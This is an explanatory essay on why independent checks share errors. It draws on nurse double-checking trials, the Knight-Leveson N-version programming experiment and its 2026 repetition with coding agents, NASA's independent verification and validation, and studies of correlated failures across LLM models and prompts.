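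Social loafing, people's tendency to try less hard at a task they share with others, probably accounts for some of the rest. The researchers measured it by comparing nurses' performance when checking alone with their performance as the first checker in an independent pair. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, detection was 26% higher when they checked alone. Westbrook also reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when checking in pairs than when checking alone. The 10% figure seems to describe each nurse's own performance, because the two nurses' combined detection rate went up.

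The rule of independence hides the first nurse's findings from the second, but both still know that the other will check. Loafing can therefore undermine the check by making each nurse miss more, without making their errors any more alike. Even checkers who have no reason to hide a fault may lack a strong reason to look for one. In Gujarat, by contrast, the prospect of a recheck seems to have made auditors more careful, probably because they could lose money or future work over a discrepancy, whereas a nurse in a simulation lost nothing when a partner caught what they had missed.

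### Which errors a second nurse catches

An earlier trial suggests that the benefit varies with the type of error. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single-checking or double-checking in a simulated case. According to ISMP's summary, double-checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a wrong weight-based dose only from 9% to 33%. A nurse can notice a wrong vial by reading the label, but has to work out the right dose to notice a wrong one.

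These checks were not fully independent either. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a first nurse who had voiced a concern, or hurried them along. The dosing result rests on only seven pairs in one group and two in the other. The trial is good evidence that a second nurse can help with a visible mistake, but much weaker evidence about whether one helps with calculations.

ISMP is more optimistic, and cites studies in which independent checks caught up to 95% of errors. That figure comes from two studies of pharmacy work, though, and other results ISMP cites are much lower. In anaesthesia, a second person caught 58% of drug errors. In a simulation where nurses checked for medicines meant for another patient, the second nurse caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. For that error, telling the checker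 exactly what to compare helped more than adding a second, independent nurse did in the 2026 trial.

### Fewer checks

The wider evidence gives little support to routinely double-checking every medicine. A systematic review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. Westbrook also cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. The study covered 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay, but because it looked at only one unit, it cannot rule out that something else improved at the same time.

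ISMP and Westbrook disagree about how much independent checks help, but both want hospitals to use fewer. ISMP would keep them for a small number of high-risk tasks, and Westbrook would let nurses decide when they need one. In the trial, nurses overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

*SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in three English trusts that will try something close to Westbrook's proposal, making a single check the default on six wards or services. Newly qualified and temporary nurses can ask for a "supported single check", in which they prepare and check the medicine themselves and consult a colleague about one specific point, such as a complex calculation. This resembles the optional checks in Sydney, where a nurse in doubt sought out a colleague. The study has no randomised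 comparison group and is meant to establish whether wards can make the change, so a larger trial will be needed to test whether patients are as safe with single checks.

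## The Knight-Leveson experiment and its repetition with coding agents

In the hospital trial, even nurses who checked independently missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. In the 1980s, software engineers began measuring the same problem in programs. They could run every program on the same million inputs and count exactly how often two were wrong on the same input. Social loafing could not affect the count, because a program runs the same way whether or not another program is given the same task.

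### N-version programming

In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed N-version programming, the classic form of design diversity. N teams, who must not talk to each other, each write a version of the same program, and another program, called the voter, takes the majority of the versions' outputs.

Advocates hoped that separate teams would make independent mistakes. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together on about three inputs in a million (3 × 0.001²), so a majority vote is over 300 times more reliable than any one program. Some advocates therefore thought that each program would need less testing than a program used alone. One advocate suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

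Engineers were using the idea before anyone had tested it properly. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways had a signalling system that turned the lights red when its two programs disagreed. Neither system could react if both programs made the same mistake at the same time.

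### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for an imaginary missile defence system. Each program read up to 100 points from a radar, tested them against 15 conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Most of the conditions were geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

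Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other but let them use any reference books, since separate companies might use the same books too. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, which Knight and Leveson removed before giving it to the students. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because using the same set for every program would have filtered out the shared faults that Knight and Leveson were looking for.

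They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the 28th program's. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and Knight and Leveson estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million such events.

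Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was wrong on under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same 1,255 inputs, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if failures were independent. The observed count is 100 standard deviations above the expected one (z = 100.51), so chance cannot explain it. Three or more programs failed on over half of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

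The results count against the explanation that the programmers shared a teacher, much as the clerk and the approver shared a manual. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, and one Virginia program failed together with one California program on 325 inputs. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that had several faults in common with others.

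None of the students gained anything from a wrong launch decision, and none could cover up for another. They had every reason to get the right answer and still went wrong in the same places, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who often knew how to get the right answer but had a reason not to report it. The experiment is therefore unusually clear evidence that errors can be dependent even when incentives are not a problem.

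### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by computing the angle at one of the points. If the points are on a line, the angle is 180 degrees when that point is between the other two and zero when it is at an end. More than one student forgot that the angle could be zero. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

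Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons of limited precision, and in borderline cases the two methods gave different answers. The fault made more than one of the four students' programs fail on the same input only eight times.

So programs can share a fault and rarely fail together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found that apparently different errors caused correlated failures, because certain inputs were hard for several parts of the solution to handle. For example, three points that are almost in a line might cause errors in calculating both the angle between them and the circle through them. Finding no common bug in two programs therefore doesn't show that they will fail independently.

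Knight and Leveson suggested two reasons why so many of the surviving faults were common. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused them the most trouble. Programmers may also make plenty of unusual mistakes, but compilers and testing catch those more easily and leave the common misconceptions behind.

### The dispute with Avizienis

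Avizienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics said that the problem was too small, with a specification of only six pages, that the programs were classroom work with too little testing, and that nobody had imposed a proper development method. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He and his colleagues had run their own study, in which six teams used six programming languages, and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

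Knight and Leveson replied that this study had counted identical faults but never measured how often the programs failed together. They also thought its 64-page specification dictated so much of the design that the teams had little room to differ. They pointed to an experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to the one Avizienis recommended. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was among its researchers.

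Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on whether the errors were independent, since their critics cited no test with a contrary result. The critics had a better case on how far the numbers generalise. Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, and suggests that using students may have raised the rate in 1986. Fewer errors need not mean less overlap between them, but nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods to find out. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming might still be worth using as long as nobody calculated its reliability by assuming independence.

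### Why isolated teams still fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically that keeping teams apart is not enough to make their errors independent. If everyone who might write a certain program did so, θ (theta) would be the proportion of their programs that fail on a given input, so harder inputs have a higher θ.

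Now choose two of these programs at random. Since their authors worked separately, the chance that both fail on a given input is θ × θ. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average of θ, which is also the chance that a random program fails on a random input. Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. If failures were independent, there would be only the first term, E[θ]². A variance is never negative, and Var(θ) is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, programs written in complete isolation will on average fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

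The effect can be very large. Suppose 99% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.5.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that one program fails | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00599 |
| Chance that both fail | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Chance that both fail, if independent overall | | | 0.000036 |

Each program fails on 0.6% of inputs. Both fail on about 2,500 inputs in a million, about 70 times the 36 expected if their failures were independent. Nearly all of those 2,500 inputs are hard. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the chance that the other program also fails on it rises from 0.6% to 42%.

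Adding more programs helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In an example that Eckhardt and Lee thought realistic, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but takes 17 under their model. On inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong, adding voters makes the result worse, because a larger vote is more likely to have a wrong majority.

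The formula gives an average over all pairs that might have been chosen, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that the formula is also hard to apply to a new project, because estimating θ for an input would take many separately written programs. An engineer with two programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs therefore can't claim that both fail together once in a million, and has to measure how often they do.

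### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population of programmers, working in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the two teams have to use different methods. Each input then has two difficulties, θA for programs written by method A and θB for programs written by method B, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

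P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but the 1% of inputs that are hard for method A are a different 1% from those that are hard for method B. Each program is exactly as reliable as before, but they now fail together on only about 11 inputs in a million, compared with 36 under independence and 2,500 when the same inputs are hard for both methods.

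Aircraft designers do something similar when they measure speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles, since a condition that disrupts one may not affect the other. It is harder to know which differences between software teams will have this effect. Separation can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch, which is why Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777. It would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, which helps catch those mistakes.

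### The experiment with coding agents

The main practical objection to N-version programming was that three programs cost roughly three times as much to write as one. AI has removed most of that cost, because a coding agent can produce a program like the students' without a human programmer. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it write and run files and correct its own errors.

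In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, using the original specification word for word. They used five tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models. Developers have since released successors to the newest of these models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model tried to write the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random test cases to qualify, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, 5 produced programs that crashed immediately and 4 produced programs that gave wrong answers.

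The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.20). This is 3.7 times the expected number, whereas the 1986 figure was about ten times. The lower ratio is weak evidence that the agents' errors overlapped less than the students' did, because it counts an input once whether two programs failed on it or twenty.

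The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 of the programs failed on the same set of inputs and two others both failed on a different set.

| Pairs of programs with at least one failure each | Number of pairs | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool | 52 | 34 (65%) |
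| Different tools | 158 | 87 (55%) |
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |

Changing the language or the tool made a small difference. The result for tools is more striking, because changing the tool nearly always meant also changing to another developer's models. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the methods did not differ enough for each to find different inputs hard. A program in Rust has to handle the same geometry as one in Python, and a model that gets a formula wrong in Python will probably get it wrong in Rust too.

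The table leaves out the programs that never failed, where the choice of tool mattered more. All 11 qualifying Codex programs handled the million inputs without failing, while every other tool produced at least one faulty program. The study can't separate the effect of the models from that of the tools around them. It also can't show what effect a different prompt would have had, because every agent worked from the same short instructions.

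### The circle error

Most of the joint failures came from two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points (the circumcircle) instead of the smallest circle that contains them. These circles are very different in size when the triangle is long and flat. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the faulty programs wrongly answer that the points don't fit.

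Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which is more than their evidence supports. They did find one real ambiguity, which is that the specification does not say which of two equivalent ways of measuring an angle to use, and under limited precision the two can give different answers in borderline cases. This ambiguity caused errors in programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro and is closely related to the trouble with cosines in 1986. The question about the circle, however, has only one correct answer, and more than half of the programs got it right. It looks like a hard input in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, since a familiar formula usually, but not always, gives the right answer. A warning in the specification would probably still have helped.

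The models may also have learnt the error from overlapping training data, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible common cause. The specification has been public since the 1980s, so several models could have seen the same faulty solutions to it. The experiment cannot separate this cause from the difficulty of the geometry. The students' programs in 1986 also failed together, although the students had not learnt from a large shared body of internet text.

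### How much voting helped

Redundancy can help even when errors are far from independent. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted an input as a failure for a group if at least two of its members were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups (68%) had no failures.

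The same calculation is possible for 1986 from the counts that Knight and Leveson published.

| Failures per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average single program | 702 | 387 |
| Average majority vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same vote, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Voting cut the students' failures by a factor of 19 and the agents' by a factor of three. The agents wrote better programs than the students, but a vote among three of the agents' programs was worse than a vote among three of the students'. If the agents' failures had been independent, voting would have made the average group more than a thousand times as reliable as a single program.

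Much of the agents' improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 56% of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures each, not far above the average of 131 for groups of three. Voting does protect well against such a program, and no group of three failed on more than 419 inputs. But a program picked at random already has a 56% chance of being one that never failed, and picking three raises the chance of no failures only to 68%. The improvement is also an average, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

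A majority vote among three programs guards against the circle error only if at most one of them has it. At least a third of the 48 programs had it, so in many groups two programs outvoted the correct one. The Swedish signalling system would have handled this case better because it stopped the trains whenever its programs disagreed. That rule needs only one correct program, but it also stops the trains whenever a single program is wrong.

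## Independent verification of software at NASA

The programmers in the 1986 experiment had no reason to hide their mistakes, but a company that writes spacecraft software may, because a fault found late can delay its work, cost it money and damage its reputation. NASA therefore has a separate organisation check its most important software. It requires that organisation to be independent in three ways, one aimed mainly at errors and two mainly at incentives.

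Engineers call this check independent verification and validation, or IV&V. Verification checks that the software matches its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. If a specification gives the wrong units, software that follows it exactly will pass verification but should fail validation.

### Three forms of independence

The standard for this work is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) explains that it distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) defines all three in detail.

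Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in building the system. They form their understanding of the problem without influence from the developers and use their own tools. Some tools, such as compilers and flight simulators, are often too expensive to build twice. Reviewers who share one with the developers should test it separately, in case it hides errors from both.

Managerial independence means the reviewers belong to an organisation outside both the company that writes the software and the office that runs the project. They decide what to examine, how to do it and which problems to pursue. Ideally they report to the developers and to senior management at the same time, so the developers cannot soften the findings first.

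Financial independence means that someone outside the project controls the reviewers' budget, much as a central fund paid the auditors in Gujarat. The developers then can't end an awkward investigation by diverting its funding.

IEEE (2025) published the current edition of the standard in August 2025. It covers systems, software and hardware, and its requirements vary with the product's "integrity level". The catalogue entry lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among its keywords, but neither the entry nor IEEE's summary gives a separate requirement for them.

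### How the forms relate to errors and incentives

Technical independence is mainly meant to make the reviewers' errors independent of the developer's. Managerial and financial independence mainly protect the reviewers' incentives by stopping the developer from controlling their work or funding. But all three forms affect both errors and incentives.

Keeping a program's developers out of the review also helps with incentives, since developers want their program to work. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014) calls this "an inherent conflict". Managerial independence affects errors as well as incentives. If developers choose what the reviewers examine, they will probably leave out the parts they wrongly believe to be sound. The reviewers will then miss the faults in those parts, even if they think differently from the developers.

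Technical independence doesn't guarantee independent errors either. The students in Virginia and California worked separately, but their programs still failed on the same inputs. Reviewers funded from an outside budget also still share some aims with the developers, because both ultimately work for NASA, which wants its missions to launch on time.

An organisation can also have one form without the others. The National Research Council describes four common arrangements:

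| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A team that reports to a part of the customer's organisation outside the project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modified | A separate company under the same project office as the developer | Partly | Partly | No |
| Internal | Another department of the developer | Partly | Partly | No |
| Embedded | Colleagues under the same management as the developers | No | No | No |

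The US Navy used the classical arrangement for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. The Space Shuttle programme used the modified arrangement, as well as internal checks at each contractor. Zelkowitz and Rus count the Shuttle's reviewers as financially independent because their budget was separate from the developers'. But both budgets came from the Shuttle programme, so it could still save money by cutting the reviewers' work.

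### From Challenger to a separate programme

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The cause was a leaking seal in a booster rocket, not software, but the accident led to a wider review of safety at NASA. According to the Inspector General, NASA set up a central safety office that year in response to the presidential commission on the accident. In 1988, the National Research Council found that the company that developed the Shuttle's software also verified it, and recommended giving responsibility for the checks to organisations outside the Shuttle programme.

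NASA began outside reviews of the Shuttle software in 1988, but the programme directed and paid the reviewers. NASA also maintained for years that its existing checks were good enough without them. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1991) was still calling on NASA to implement independent oversight.

NASA later separated the work further from the projects under review. In 1993 it founded an agency-wide IV&V programme, based in Fairmont, West Virginia. According to a NASA briefing (2014), the agency began funding the programme from its general overheads in 2003. The programme's director reports to the agency's Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance, according to NASA's *IV&V Organization*. Goddard Space Flight Center, which builds spacecraft itself, provides administrative support.

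NASA's *SWE-223*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, makes the Fairmont facility the sole provider of these reviews and requires that they be funded from outside the project's budget. A project that wants to reduce or skip its review needs the approval of the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance, so its manager can't drop the reviewers just to save money.

A separate budget can still be too small. For fiscal year 2014, NASA identified 17 projects that needed IV&V but could pay for only 13. It could have paid for only nine without an extra $7.8 million in that year's appropriation. The Inspector General found that the programme was spending about a third of its budget on facilities and administration, and had paid $993,000 to replace the roof of a building NASA didn't own.

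### A fault the reviewers did not reach

In May 1992, as the shuttle Endeavour approached a stranded Intelsat communications satellite, the shuttle's software failed to complete a calculation needed for the rendezvous. The calculation, called Lambert, repeatedly improves an estimate until successive results agree closely enough. The crew eventually caught the satellite.

The program mixed single-precision numbers, which hold roughly seven digits, with double-precision numbers, which hold roughly sixteen. Suppose one variable holds a distance in double precision, as 6,712,345.678 metres, and another holds it in single precision, as 6,712,346. A program that repeats its calculation until the two agree to within 0.1 metres will never finish.

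The National Research Council found that the outside reviewers had come close to finding this fault. After an earlier problem with precision, the board that controlled the Shuttle's software asked for a search for similar cases. Intermetrics, one of the review contractors, built a tool that found over 3,400 places where the primary flight software assigned a number of one precision to a variable of another. But to save money, the programme limited the analysis to safety-critical functions before a flight in 1991. The Lambert calculation was not classed as safety-critical, so Intermetrics never investigated its loss of precision in detail.

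The Council concluded that Intermetrics "may well have discovered the Lambert error" if it had been allowed to continue. The review could miss the error without anyone wanting a faulty program to fly. The programme office wanted to save money, and because it controlled the reviewers' budget, its priorities also limited what they examined. The reviewers had the skill and the tool to look further, but not the authority or the money. But reviewers with their own limited budget might also have started with safety-critical code, so financial independence alone might not have been enough.

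The developer's own checks were unlikely to catch the fault. IBM, which wrote the primary software, said it had coded the program properly and the program had passed its tests. That could be true despite the failure, because the requirements themselves specified the precision of the Lambert variables. IBM's inspection process did not forbid mixing precisions. Rockwell, which wrote the backup software, required programmers to provide written justification for some kinds of mixing, so an inspector trained at Rockwell might have questioned what IBM's inspectors accepted.

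Software checks on a later project, the communications satellite TDRS-K, were independent technically but not managerially or financially. NASA identified the satellite's software as a candidate for IV&V in 2009 but did not have the money to review it. The project's managers arranged extra checks by people who had not developed the software, but kept control of the work and the budget. After launch, the software let noise from a gyro, an instrument that senses the spacecraft's orientation, interfere with the satellite's orbit operations, and controllers had to send a correction. The Inspector General acknowledged that the IV&V programme might also have missed this fault. But the programme had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function, and could have examined the software that controlled the gyro.

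### What the reviews found

The Shuttle ran its primary software on four computers and the backup software on a fifth. This is a form of design diversity, but the interface between the two programs was a new place for faults. Each contractor's inspections relied on the other's description of the interface. The outside reviewers reported four severe problems in the interface. One could have shut down all the main engines, and the other three could have destroyed the shuttle if the crew had needed the backup during an aborted ascent.

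Zelkowitz and Rus examined the 777 issues that the Shuttle's reviewers recorded between 1988 and mid-1999. Most concerned documentation, programming style or faults that the crew would not notice. Of the remaining 164 issues, 80 led to proposed changes to the software, including 13 that dealt with possible dangers to a mission or its crew. Another 64 needed no change, and 20 led the developer to reconsider or explain its tests.

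Software released before the reviews began flew with nine errors of the most severe kind, which could cause the loss of the shuttle or its crew. Software released afterwards flew with one, in code that never ran. The drop is encouraging, but the comparison had no control group. Developers were improving their own inspections in the same years, and there had been less time to find errors in the newer software. Zelkowitz and Rus also did the study under a subcontract from NASA's IV&V facility. The count measures risk more than harm, since the National Research Council reported in 1993 that none of the known errors of this kind had taken effect in flight.

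The developer's own defect reports give some idea of how much the reviewers added. Over ten releases, the developer of the primary software found 886 defects before release and 209 afterwards. The reviewers raised 24 of their more serious issues before release and 27 afterwards, equivalent to 3% and 13% of the developer's totals. Their contribution was therefore proportionally larger after release, when the developer had already removed most of the defects it would find. These percentages are approximate because some of the reviewers' issues concerned the backup software or turned out not to be defects.

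### Whether it is worth the cost

The Shuttle reviews cost $3–3.5 million a year in the late 1990s, about 3% of the budget for developing and checking the software. Zelkowitz and Rus cite earlier research on similar NASA software that estimated the return at 1.3 to 1.8 times the investment. This range is plausible, but far below the return of 83 to 1 that NASA's IV&V facility reported in 2006. The facility converted that return into a benefit of $1.6 billion for the year.

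*Rocket science and big money*, an essay on that claim, shows that the figure of 83 is an average of weights NASA gave to issues, not a return on investment. Each weight represented how much more an issue might cost to fix later, up to 200 for an issue found in the requirements. NASA divided the total weight, 186,505, by the number of issues, 2,239. The calculation leaves out what the reviews cost and what the repairs would have cost. It also assumes that nobody else would have found any of the issues until the software was in use. If the developers would have found each one in the next phase of work, the same method gives less than 3 to 1.

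### Reviewers who know the system less well

Outside reviewers have to learn a system that its builders already know, and their findings may arrive late. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that the further its reviewers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to become useful. NASA partly addresses this by giving reviewers time, and some have spent decades learning the systems they check. NASA also reports that new tools and perspectives uncovered problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, despite the work of its best engineers.

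Closer contact with developers makes reviewers better informed but can make them less independent. The Shuttle's reviewers worked alongside the developers and mostly evaluated the developers' tests instead of running their own. Intermetrics also supplied the compiler for the flight software, which gave it detailed knowledge but also a commercial reason to overlook faults in its own product. It still filed five reports on misused memory addresses that led to changes in the compiler or documentation.

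### A shared specification

Reviewers can also miss a fault because they start from the same faulty specification as the developers. Separate programming teams face this problem too. On the Shuttle, NASA wrote the requirements and the contractors implemented them. The National Research Council found that in their inspections, the developers mostly compared one description of the software with another and did not check whether the original requirements were right. The Council could not identify any coordinated analysis of the whole system that would have caught such mistakes.

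Technical independence is a partial answer, because reviewers who form their own understanding of the problem can challenge the specification as well as the program. The 24 early issues in the ten Shuttle releases arose during requirements analysis and development, so the reviewers were at work before the code was finished. Differences between programs can also expose a gap in the requirements. In two severe issues from the early 1990s, both concerning aborted missions, the backup program behaved differently from the primary program because its requirements left out something that the primary requirements covered.

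NASA uses one facility for every review, which is another possible common cause of errors. NASA (2026) reports that the same software weaknesses appear in several of its vehicles. A facility that reviews them all can more easily recognise a fault it has seen before, but if its methods miss a certain kind of fault, they may miss it on every mission.

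## Changing the prompt or the model in AI-written code

Ron and colleagues' experiment left open whether a different prompt would make coding agents' programs fail on different inputs. The question matters to anyone building a pipeline because rewriting a prompt costs almost nothing, while a second model usually means paying another supplier. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt, the model and the programming language, and measured how much each change reduced shared failures.

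### Twelve models and three prompts

The tasks were 224 programming-contest problems. Each had a precise statement and only one correct output for every input, which left little room for misreading. The researchers began with 1,651 problems and dropped those with very short solutions. They also dropped those that were too easy or too hard, because they could learn little about how much errors overlap when nearly all programs pass or nearly all fail.

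Twelve models solved each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three prompts. A plain prompt asked only for the program, a step-by-step prompt told the model to reason before writing it, and an unconventional prompt asked for a creative solution. Every model wrote five programs for each combination of language and prompt, which comes to 900 programs per problem.

Programs had to pass three basic tests to qualify, and 41% did not. The researchers ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of 21 edge cases, which are valid but extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allows.

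### A score for shared failures

Suppose two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests. If their failures are independent, they should fail together on about Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T tests. The overlap score compares this figure with O, the number of tests that both programs actually fail, and divides the difference by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce:

score = (O − FᵢFⱼ/T) / √[FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1))]

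For example, if two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests, independence predicts 1.6 shared failures (4 × 4 / 10), with a standard deviation of 0.8. If they share 3 failures, the score is (3 − 1.6) / 0.8 = 1.75. Independence predicts a score of 0, and a negative score means the programs tend to fail on different tests.

The mean score on the ordinary tests was 2.04. The score is the ordinary correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. With ten tests, the maximum is 3, which two programs reach only by failing on exactly the same tests. A score of 2.04 is therefore high, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.68.

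On edge cases the mean rose to 3.39, which Nogueira and colleagues interpret as stronger overlap on difficult inputs. Most of the rise comes from using 21 tests instead of ten, which would put the score at about 3.0 even if the correlation had stayed at 0.68. The correlation on edge cases works out at roughly 0.77, so overlap did increase.

The score also treats all tests as equally hard. Differences in difficulty alone can produce overlap, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, so we can't tell from a mean of 2.04 how much the models have in common. Comparing pairs that share a model or prompt with pairs that don't is more informative, because both kinds of pair faced the same tests.

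Using different models instead of the same one lowered the programs' score by 0.36, while using different prompts lowered it by only 0.03. These differences correspond to drops in correlation of about 0.12 and 0.01. On edge cases, changing the model lowered the score by 0.78.

The prompts, including the request for a creative solution, barely changed how the code looked, either. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two C++ programs for the same problem averaged 0.76 if one model wrote both and 0.55 if different models did. Using the same prompt for both raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03. The creative prompt slightly lowered the share of fully correct programs, from 40.0% with the plain prompt to 37.8%.

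### How much voting gained

The researchers then simulated majority votes among three or five programs. They measured "redundancy effectiveness", the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. For example, suppose single programs solve 80% of problems, and voting would raise this to 90% if failures were independent. If voting raises it only to 84%, redundancy effectiveness is 0.4 (4 points out of 10).

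| Feature | Three programs, all the same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, all the same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models therefore helped much more than mixing prompts. With three versions, each of the twelve models did better when combined with other models than with more programs of its own. Even so, the average gain from voting was always less than half of what was possible. Reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, slightly worse than GPT-OSS alone at 0.98.

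A group of programs that share a prompt usually comes from several models, so the rise from 0.41 to 0.44 shows what mixing prompts adds when the models already differ. It doesn't show what a developer who gives one model two roles needs to know, which is how much mixing prompts adds when the model is the same. The figure of 0.27 for groups from a single model gives some indication. If the researchers drew these groups at random, about eight in nine mixed prompts, and most mixed languages too. Voting within these groups still delivered only about a quarter of the possible gain.

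Changing the language gave a moderate benefit, and work on formal specifications, which state in logic what a program must do, provides some support for this. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of incorrect specifications written by the same models. When both were in the same formal language, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. When they were in two languages chosen to differ, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

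The overlap score can also miss a shared mistake. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In one problem about how values are connected on a grid, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most had the same fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Programs from two models can share this fault but fail different tests, so their errors may look independent.

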